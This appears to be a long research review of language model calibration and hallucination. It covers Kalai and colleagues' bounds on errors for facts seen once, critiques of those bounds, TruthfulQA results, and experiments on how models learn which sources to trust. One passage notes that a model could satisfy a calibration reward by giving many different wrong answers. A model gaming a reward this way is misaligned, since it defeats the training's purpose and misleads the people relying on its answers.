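Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improved calibration by changing only the prompt. They showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident the models were in it. Models were more confident when the answer was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. Presenting it as the user's reduced the ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how they asked for the confidence. But they asked about all four options for each question, and three of those are wrong, so almost anything that lowered an overconfident model's confidence would have reduced the ECE. The gain may be smaller for the answers a model chooses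 itself.

Other fixes change the training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) normally keeps widening the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses. Huang and colleagues capped that gap, which reduced confident errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35% compared with standard DPO.

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. One way is to ask the model for its confidence and subtract a Brier penalty from its reward. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence but 0.25 at 50%, and the expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found that rewards of this type gave good calibration.

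Yu and colleagues instead reward a correct answer more when the model's other answers to the question agree with it, and a wrong answer more when they disagree. This reduced the Llama model's average calibration error from 0.107 before training to 0.056. A model could satisfy this calibration reward by giving many different wrong answers, so they combine it with a reward for correctness and phase it in gradually. Even so, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 50% to 46%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* finds a similar trade-off between accuracy and calibration in earlier methods that optimise both together.

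### When most of the text is wrong

All these tests count an answer as correct if it matches a reference answer, which quiz writers take care to get right. Pretraining, however, calibrates a model's confidence to how often an answer appears in text. The two standards agree on ordinary trivia because most texts that answer such questions do so correctly.

A model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right when the question has a popular myth as its usual answer. Suppose that 80% of the texts that answer a question repeat a myth. An ideal estimator would give the myth in about 40 of 50 samples, so its confidence in the myth would be 80%. This is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of what the next text will say, but the myth is false, so the calibration error against the truth would be 0.8 on a set of such questions. Pretraining wouldn't correct this, because the loss is lowest when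 the model's probabilities match the text.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their theory applies only to questions whose correct answers are distributed as they are in the training text. They expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but did not test this.

A good overall score can also hide overconfidence on some kinds of questions, because calibration is measured across the whole set. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers. It gets 800 of 950 ordinary questions right, but none of the 50 questions about myths. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero. But someone who asked only about the myths would get a false answer every time, with 80% confidence.

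## Why would a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

A base model would state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn to spell from examples because the same words recur, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. If the date is missing from the training text, the model can only guess or decline, and pretraining pushes it to guess about as often as the text gives dates.

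In the 2025 preprint of the article, Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### What the proof assumes

The training text is finite and contains no errors, though it may contain many responses such as "I don't know", which count as valid. Every plausible statement is either valid or an error, and a longer response is an error if it contains any falsehood.

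These assumptions alone don't force a model to make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could always say "I don't know", or recite random passages from its error-free training text. Either way, it would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very poorly. A model that matched the distribution of text perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an impractically large amount of training data. The proof therefore has to use the fact that pretraining fits a model to a limited sample of text.

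### Using a model to judge statements

The central idea is that a model that generates valid statements can also recognise them, because it must give them higher probabilities than it gives to errors. If nobody could learn to tell valid statements from errors, then no well-fitted model could avoid generating errors. Kalai and colleagues make this precise as follows:

1. They build an imaginary test in which half the statements come from the distribution of the training text, so they are all valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.
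2. They turn the language model into a judge. It accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it.
3. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that this judge gets wrong.

They then prove that, for any language model,

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

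The error rate on the left is the probability that the model generates an error. The second term on the right is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the text.

For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Of these dates, 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability is just below it. The judge therefore rejects every date, and its only mistake is rejecting the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are 0.9973 to four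 decimal places.

The proof has separate cases for statements above and below the threshold. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2 × number of errors) of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/(number of errors). The factor of 2 comes from this probability being at least twice the error's share of the test.

Below the threshold, the judge's only mistake is to reject valid statements. These statements' share of the training text is twice their share of the test. The model must generate statements from below the threshold about as often as the text does, to within δ. Valid statements can make up little of that output because each has such a low probability, so nearly all of it must be errors.

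The argument is much the same when the model answers questions, except that the second term uses the largest number of valid responses to any question and the smallest number of errors.

### Birthdays and the Good–Turing estimate

To apply the bound to birthdays, Kalai and colleagues need to estimate how often a model will face a question whose answer was not in its training text. They use a method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953. The chance that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen is roughly the share of items in the sample that appeared exactly once.

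If we remove one statement from a collection of birthday statements and treat it as newly arrived, it is new to the rest of the collection exactly when the person appears nowhere else. If 20% of the statements are about people who appear only once, then 20% would have been new in this sense, so a fresh statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

Suppose the training text gives birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If a base model matches the text, about 20% of the birthdays it gives will be for people whose birthdays are missing from the text. It has a 1 in 365 chance of getting each of these right, so about 19.9% of all the birthdays it gives will be wrong. The number of birthdays mentioned only once indicates how many others are missing. A model that memorised every date it has seen would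 still get the ones mentioned once right.

The formal result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With one million examples it falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand the formula guarantees nothing. The simple statement that a model errs on at least 20% of birthdays is therefore an approximation for very large collections.

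The bound can't be made much stronger. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training text and, for other questions, picks one of the possible answers at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is very unlikely to exceed about 20.1%.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text only partly prevents false statements. If the text answers nine in ten questions about birthdays with a date and declines to answer the tenth, a calibrated model will give a date 90% of the time even for people it has never encountered. It has learned how often writers decline to answer, which has little to do with whether the model has seen the date.

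### Facts that appear many times

Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the share seen only once is zero and the bound does not imply any errors. Models rarely get them wrong. More text would not necessarily make every fact as well covered as capitals, because in many collections a roughly constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. Kalai and Vempala (2024) make this point in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and suggest that many facts in public meeting notes, for example, appear nowhere else.

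Chatbots have also been notorious for inventing references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, such as their authors' web pages and other papers, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore accept that the birthday argument doesn't explain the invented references, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would.

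The general bound covers such failures too, because a model that represents a subject badly will also misjudge statements about it. A trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two, can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of" if the pronoun came earlier. It will be wrong at least half the time on an even mix of sentences about women and men, however often it has seen both. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, probably in part because it reads tokens rather than letters. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

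### The earlier theorem

Kalai and Vempala linked hallucination to facts seen only once in training. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", and a model that rates such sentences as likely is a good predictor. But nearly all the new sentences of this kind that it writes will be false.

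Their theorem concerns a model that writes without a prompt. Each training document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and there are far more plausible falsehoods than truths. They also assume that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Their simplest bound then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

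where n is the number of training documents. If half of the posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The 2026 article extends this result to questions and to responses that decline to answer, and derives it from the more general argument about judging statements.

### Why a truthful model must be miscalibrated

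The bounds imply errors only if the miscalibration, δ, is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. A miscalibrated model could lower its cross-entropy loss by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by the same factor, a simple change that pretraining should find. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor is exactly δ in size.

A model that never makes errors on unlearnable facts must therefore have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues conclude that models trained to avoid hallucination "should be poorly calibrated". They are not using "calibrated" in the previous section's sense, where it was desirable for a model's confidence in its answers to match how often they are right. Calibration in the theorem compares what the model generates with what the text contains.

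A model's answers can be perfectly calibrated even when δ is not zero. Suppose the training text would answer each of 100 questions about birthdays with a date. A model knows 80 of the dates, gives those with complete confidence, and says "I don't know" to the other 20 questions. Its answers are perfectly calibrated because it is certain of them and always right. But it declines to answer 20% of the time where the text never does, so δ is 0.2. That is just enough to cancel the errors that the bound would otherwise require. A user would prefer this model to one that matched the text.

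The distinction also weakens some of the evidence that base models satisfy the theorem's condition. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but Kalai and Vempala note that this differs from the calibration in their theorem. Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration using agreement between sampled answers, and they describe this as "a very specific type" of calibration. The case for a small δ therefore rests mainly on the argument about the loss.

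### Experiments with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which helps explain why the error rate didn't reach 100%. The relationship varied with the model and data, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

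They then fine-tuned small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on invented biographies and deliberately made the models miscalibrated. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40% in one model, T5-Small. Its accuracy at completing a particular fact stayed about the same. Without the repetition, that accuracy kept improving, but false statements remained common. In two GPT-2 models, early repetition reduced false statements by only 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased them. The method could also make a model insert the repeated facts where they don't belong.

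### Objections to the theorems

Some critics object that the theorems leave out most of what makes a statement true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, note that the 2024 framework counts a statement as a fact simply because it can occur in the source of the training text. Within that framework, nothing in a statement's meaning can help a model work out whether it is true. Real facts often do contain clues, though. For example, a surname may suggest where someone was born, so a model can do better than chance on birthplaces it has never seen.

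One possible reply is that the theorems are restricted to arbitrary facts for this reason. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version in which some unseen statements are moderately more likely than others, and they expect fewer hallucinations where there are patterns to learn. The general bound of 2026 holds for any kind of fact, but using it requires showing that the model is bad at judging statements of that kind.

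Das and Srivastava also question whether calibration causes the falsehoods. They keep the 2024 assumptions about facts but drop the requirement that the model be calibrated, and look at how often a model generates any statement that was not in its training text, which they call innovation. Suppose at most a million true statements and a billion plausible ones are missing from the training text. Their bound then implies a probability of at least 95% that at least 98% of the model's new statements are false, whether or not it is calibrated.

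This means that miscalibration is necessary for avoiding these errors but not sufficient. A model that gives every stranger's birthday as 1 January is badly calibrated and almost always wrong. To be truthful, a model has to depart from the text by stating fewer things it has no basis for. It can still say "I don't know", because a response that already appears in the training text doesn't count as innovation. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on whether statements are true could let a model say new things with fewer errors.

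Guo and Li (2026) object in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that calibration forces a model to give some probability to facts it has never seen, so the theorems can't explain errors that persist when a model is free to decline to answer. They consider a simpler task in which the model has seen every fact it needs and only has to recognise which statements are among those facts. If its memory is limited, the most efficient strategy still makes it confident in some false statements.

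Their theorem gives the amount of memory a model needs to avoid such mistakes. When true statements are a tiny fraction of plausible ones, a model that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts 1% of falsehoods needs about 6.6 bits of memory per fact. Reducing that to one falsehood in a million takes about 20 bits, and each further halving takes another bit. A model can save memory by forgetting some facts, but then it will fail to answer questions about them. The memory requirement may help explain why models invent references, since a model can have seen a title many times and still lack the memory to distinguish it from every plausible imitation. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern of errors in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on book identification numbers.

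Russ Abbott makes a more basic objection in a blog post about OpenAI's summary of the preprint. He argues that there was nothing to explain, because language models learn to produce fluent text and nobody should expect them to separate true statements from false ones. The theorems are consistent with his point that pretraining doesn't directly teach models to do this, but they also predict which errors to expect. Fluency alone doesn't explain why models are so much better at recalling capitals than obscure people's birthdays.

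### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the idea that no language model can avoid making things up, though titles such as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* have encouraged it. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample, a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it isn't much use for conversation.

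Other theorists defend some form of inevitability. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that hallucinations may be reduced when new questions resemble the training data, but are unavoidable when a model can face any question. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make errors as rare as one likes, even if some always remain among infinitely many possible questions. The proof doesn't show that anyone could collect that much data. But the paper also points out that, in practice, the probability of an error matters rather than the number of possible errors.

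The bounds for facts seen once are a poor guide to how often an assistant will hallucinate. Post-training can teach it to decline questions that its training text would have answered, which increases δ and removes the guarantee of errors. An assistant can also look up a birthday that was never in its training data. Lookup helps even with facts that were in the data, because a database can store them exactly. Guo and Li similarly argue that a model's memory is no longer the limit when the facts are stored outside it.

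Neither remedy is complete. A search may find nothing, and the assistant must then choose between guessing and admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most popular tests reward guessing. Search also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters, where the question already contains all the information the model needs.

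## How does a base model handle sources of uneven reliability?

The theorems about birthdays assume that the training text contains no errors, but real training text comes from sources that differ widely in how often they are right. A base model can often estimate from the wording of a passage what kind of source wrote it, and it then predicts what such a source would write next. The same model may therefore answer a question correctly in one passage and incorrectly in another.

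### Prediction as a weighted mixture

Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer a certain kind of question come from careful sources, which are right 95% of the time. The other 30% come from careless sources, which are right 40% of the time. An ideal estimator weights each source's likely answer by the probability that this source is writing:

p(answer | context) = sum over sources of p(source | context) × p(answer | source, context)

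If the context gives no clue about the source, the true answer gets 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.785, or 78.5%.

Now suppose the page has a list of references, as do 57% of careful pages and 7% of careless ones. Careful pages with references make up 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.399 of all pages, and careless pages with references make up 0.30 × 0.07 = 0.021. The probability that the source is careful is therefore 0.399 / 0.420, or 95%. The probability of the true answer is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 92.25%.

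A mistake earlier in the passage has the opposite effect. Careful sources get 5% of these questions wrong and careless ones 60%, so a single wrong answer lowers the probability that the source is careful from 70% to about 16%. If a source's answers are otherwise independent of one another, the model then gives the true answer to the next question a probability of only 49%.

The estimator has the same information about what careful sources say in all three cases, and only its estimate of who is writing changes. Even if it assigned 100% probability to the source being careful, it would give the true answer only 95% probability, because careful sources are wrong 5% of the time.

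The output of greedy decoding also depends on whether careless writers make the same mistake. If the true answer has a probability of 49% and these writers all repeat one myth, the myth gets the other 51% and greedy decoding produces it. If they make several different mistakes instead, the true answer is still the most probable, so greedy decoding produces the truth.

A neural network has no explicit list of sources, so the formula describes an ideal that real models may only approximate. Experiments have tested several parts of the formula.

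### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of whether models repeat human errors, calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the model's training text makes it likely. The paper contrasts this with a failure to learn, such as GPT-3 answering 14,812 instead of 152,643 when asked for 1,241 × 123. A model that had learned more from the same text would presumably do better at multiplication, but it could be more likely to repeat a popular myth.

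Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. To produce 437 of the questions, they tested candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without this test.

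An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is always truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. When a person with internet access answered a sample of the questions, 94% of the answers were truthful and 87% were both truthful and informative.

Larger models gave fewer true answers. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, answered 37.0% of the questions truthfully, and the largest, with 175 billion, answered 20.4% truthfully. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model's answer was that you smash a mirror, and the largest model's was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Much of the small models' lead came from answers like the first one, which are true but uninformative. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 14.2% for the smallest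 model and 18.2% for the largest.

To check that the questions weren't badly worded or confusing, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each to remove the misconception. GPT-3 had said that broomsticks can be used for flying, but when asked about mops, it said they can be used to clean floors. Larger models did better on these control questions. This is good evidence that their errors on the original questions came mostly from imitation, though other weaknesses may also have contributed.

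The text in front of the question had a large effect. These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Text before the question | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with correct answers (the standard prompt) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Nothing | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| The opening of a blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| A chat between two users | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Instructions to a careful professor, then correct trivia answers | 58.1% | 21.4% |
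| Three answers in the style of a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |

As the mixture model predicts, prompting GPT-3 with the conspiracy theorist's answers led it to claim that the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, diabetes, autism and other conditions. When prompted with the instructions to the professor, it wrote that aspartame is not known to cause any health problems.

The professor prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but it added very little correct information. It included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and the share of informative answers fell from 97.6% to 63.3%. A prompt can thus make a base model continue text as a cautious writer would without much improving its knowledge of myths.

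Correct trivia answers in the prompt didn't help, even though they might suggest a careful source. This is partly because Lin and colleagues had used the same prompt to discard questions that GPT-3 got right. On the 380 questions they hadn't checked this way, the prompt still did worse than no prompt, but by only about half as much. Another likely reason is that superstitious people also know where the 1992 Olympics took place, so answering that correctly is poor evidence that a writer isn't superstitious.

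The finding about size no longer holds. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the test's creators, reports that more capable base models now tend to score higher. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, a gap the paper attributes to post-training.

Researchers have also criticised the multiple-choice form of the test, which became popular because it is easy to mark. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple procedure could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Many false options were paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was often the right answer. The creators responded with a new version with one true and one false answer per question. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old version, so the extra options had probably not helped them much.

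The new version is also flawed, because an answer's style helps predict whether it is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of style, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It correctly sorted 68.9% of the answers into true and false without using the questions. According to the project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since the truthful reply to a question about a myth is often "no".

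These flaws don't undermine the results for GPT-3 above, because the models wrote their own answers. The flaws are a bigger problem for experiments that train a model on TruthfulQA, since the model could learn to say "no" more often instead of learning to be truthful.

### Do models group truthful sources together?

In the invented example, careful sources formed a group with a known reliability. Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models learn such groups from their training text. They call each source an agent and a group of similar agents a persona. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, write in a similar formal style and agree on many facts. A model that has learned a truthful persona could predict that a member of the group will be right even on a subject where the training text has no examples from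 that member.

Joshi and colleagues looked for such a persona in Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. They trained probes to predict whether Alpaca's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be true, using the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. The best probe did better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65%. This fits the persona hypothesis, but a probe could also succeed by detecting which questions are hard.

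They then fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, as well as on 83 questions about other misconceptions. People judged these shares of the answers to be true:

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA | Other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA questions with true answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA questions with false answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
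| Ordinary trivia questions | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| Questions from web searches | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The training questions contained no facts that would help answer the test questions, and fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers didn't produce the same gain. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning switched the model to a truthful persona it had already learned. They got the full effect with 20% of the questions, which also suggests the model was not learning many new facts.

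But the gain on the other misconceptions was much smaller, about 5 percentage points, and each figure had a margin of error of more than 10 points. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have learned partly to contradict the question. Namjoo and colleagues found that models can learn this kind of shortcut from TruthfulQA. They trained classifiers on it and tested them on pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one. One classifier, based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, was right only 27% of the time. The large drop after training on false answers may have a similar explanation, because a model that learns to accept whatever a question presupposes will repeat other myths too.

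Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial experiment. They invented arithmetic symbols with two possible meanings each and counted one meaning as true. For example, if a symbol's true meaning is addition, putting it between 3 and 2 gives 5, but an agent that takes it to mean subtraction gets 1. Each equation began with a marker identifying its agent. They trained a small transformer on these equations using only next-token prediction.

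Three agents, A, B and C, used all four symbols. Four others, D to G, used only three, and the experiment tested what the model would predict for them on the fourth. In one version of the data, A and B used each symbol's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and C did so at most 20% of the time. The model then predicted true answers on the fourth symbol for G, which had been truthful on the other three, and false answers for D, which had not been.

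In another version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two symbols, with little overlap. The model had still seen the true meaning of every symbol, but it now predicted false answers for G on the fourth symbol, because the agent most like G on the other symbols used the false meaning for that one. The model generalised truthfulness only when truthful agents had enough in common.

In the version with truthful personas, probes could recover both the true and the false answer to equations with the fourth symbol. For G, they recovered the true answer every time and the false one 79% of the time, compared with 46% and 24% for probes for an unrelated calculation. The model apparently computed both answers and used the agent's marker to choose between them, which is close to how the mixture model works. This shows that a model can have the right answer available and still write the wrong one.

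Real text is less orderly, because web pages often give only indirect clues to who wrote them, and a source that is careful about politics may be careless about medicine. Joshi and colleagues also made the true and false meanings equally easy to compute. If false answers are usually harder to learn than true ones, that difference alone might lead training to favour the truth.

### When does training itself favour the truth?

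Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with 5,000 mathematics problems. Each appears twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the errors differ randomly from problem to problem. In another, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type use the same false rule. A model that only matched frequencies would divide its probability equally between right and wrong solutions in both versions.

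The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = p(correct) ÷ (p(correct) + sum of p(each possible wrong solution))

A share of 50% means no preference. Krestnikov also used two pairwise measures, which compare the correct solution with just one wrong one. The table gives all the results for the transformers in the main experiment, in per cent:

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution wins | Consistent false rule: share |
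|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

When the errors were random, the largest model preferred the correct solution 59.0% of the time, a real but modest preference. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solution. Shares fell slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to have higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model preferred the correct one 49.3% of the time.

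The pairwise measures make the preference look much larger because an error can take many forms. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions, and a model gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. The model has no preference for truth over error. But if we compare the correct solution with any single wrong one, the correct one is always more probable, with 50/55, or 91%, of their combined probability. The problems in the table had 12 possible errors on average. For the largest model, the pairwise measures overstated the excess above 50% by a factor of three to four.

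The small models' low shares don't show that they preferred errors, because the test could have missed a small preference for the truth. In a related test, even with error-free training text, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave more than a third of the measured probability to wrong solutions, while one with 86 million gave them almost none. In a second collection of problems, the preference for the truth was already present at 12 million parameters.

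Krestnikov had expected the preference to come from compression. A model can learn one rule for all the correct solutions but has to memorise random errors one by one, so the correct solutions should take less space to store. Two experiments designed to confirm this failed to do so. For example, when the number of false rules rose from one to two, the correct solution won 79% of the pairs instead of 47%, but its share of the probability stayed at about 48%. It won more pairs only because the false half of the probability was now split between two solutions. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows as the false system becomes more complicated.

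It did matter whether the model could predict which error would appear. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was 54% to 57% when the error was chosen at random, but 43% to 45% when one digit in the problem determined it. The models may have become less sure of the correct solution without preferring the error. In the model with 474 million parameters, for example, the correct solution still had a 65% share when Krestnikov compared it with that error alone.

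One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution. The largest of the small models favored the correct solution over the false one, at 55.6%. So models don't always favor a false rule as much as the truth, and nobody has explained why they do for some false rules and not others.

Frequency also matters. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, rising to 90% when the share was 80%. Outnumbering the correct solutions made less difference when the errors were random. With four different errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the largest of the small models gave it 36%.

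Random errors also do less harm than a consistent false rule when a model writes an answer. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on the false rule. Part of this difference arises because random errors split the probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely one without having a majority.

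These results come from small models and mostly from mathematics, where a few rules determine every correct answer. No rule determines a person's birthday, so a model can't learn true dates more easily than false ones. Krestnikov also trained models on encyclopedia paragraphs altered by consistent substitutions, such as "Tokyo" for every "Paris". The models favoured the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. A popular myth is more like such a substitution than a random mistake, since many people give the same wrong answer. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect training alone to remove myths, but they suggest that unrelated mistakes partly cancel out.

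### Learning which source to believe

A model could overcome a consistent error if it learned that the source of the error is unreliable. Two experiments gave models evidence about the reliability of sources without telling them which source to believe.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used a 2.8-billion-parameter open model, Pythia, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training then had two stages:

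1. The model learned from definitions, such as one that links xyz to Cleopatra, and from separate questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag contradicted the answers.
2. The model learned new definitions for other people, again with one tag or the other, but without any questions or answers.

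Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the people from the second stage. It did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so the model could only have learned the difference between them from the first stage.

The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the content of the reliable ones more when answering questions. Cross-entropy on the definitions alone did not reward this difference, since the second stage contained no questions on which it could lower the loss. A model can thus learn to reproduce what an unreliable source says while relying on it less than on a reliable source elsewhere.

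The model sometimes gave the tag more weight than other evidence. In a variation, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made each tag accurate for only 95% of the people in the first stage. When they asked for a person's name, the model gave the name from a reliably tagged definition more often than the name from an unreliably tagged one, even where the answers contradicted the reliably tagged definition and supported the other. When the tags carried no information, the model ignored them and relied on whether a definition agreed with the answers.

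The effect was small but appeared in several model families and became noticeable at about a billion parameters. It weakened when each training step averaged over more examples and almost vanished when each step used nearly the whole dataset, though the models also did worse overall then. One possible explanation is that the first stage makes the updates from reliably tagged definitions point in the same direction as those from the matching questions. Training on a new definition with that tag would then also improve the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment, but they don't know what produces it.

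They also couldn't explain the results for a third tag, which the model had not seen before. On questions that asked for the person's name, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. So in the two-stage version, the model had learned to discount a source with a bad record, but it gave an unknown source at least as much credit as a reliable one. When they combined both stages of training, the model did better with the reliable tag.

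In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested a more direct conflict between two sources. They invented 60 chatbots and two publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a named source, which agreed with one publication or the other. The GPT-3 base model then had to choose between the publications when recalling what the other 20 chatbots do.

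| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model followed the more reliable source even when that source was wrong a quarter of the time. It followed that source more than three quarters of the time, as we would expect if it always gave the most probable answer instead of giving each answer as often as it was likely to be right. But the task only required the model to repeat a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make it behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

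### From tagged sentences to ordinary pretraining

These two experiments show that next-token prediction can teach a model which source to rely on, but not how much this happens when a model learns from trillions of words of web text. Both experiments fine-tuned pretrained models on small artificial datasets in which a short, consistent marker stood next to every claim. On a web page, the publisher's name may appear only once or not at all, and the training text may contain few other documents that confirm or contradict the page's claims. Some developers have tried to make sources easier to identify by adding labels to the pretraining text.

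It is also unclear how finely a model would divide its sources. TechNews was equally reliable about every chatbot, so a single estimate of its accuracy was enough. A real newspaper might need separate estimates for its news reports, health column and horoscopes. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment suggests a model can get such estimates badly wrong when different sources are reliable on different subjects.

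Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what unreliable sources say, so it doesn't learn to contradict them even when it learns which sources are reliable. That knowledge should matter most when the context doesn't show who is answering, as is often the case with a plain question.

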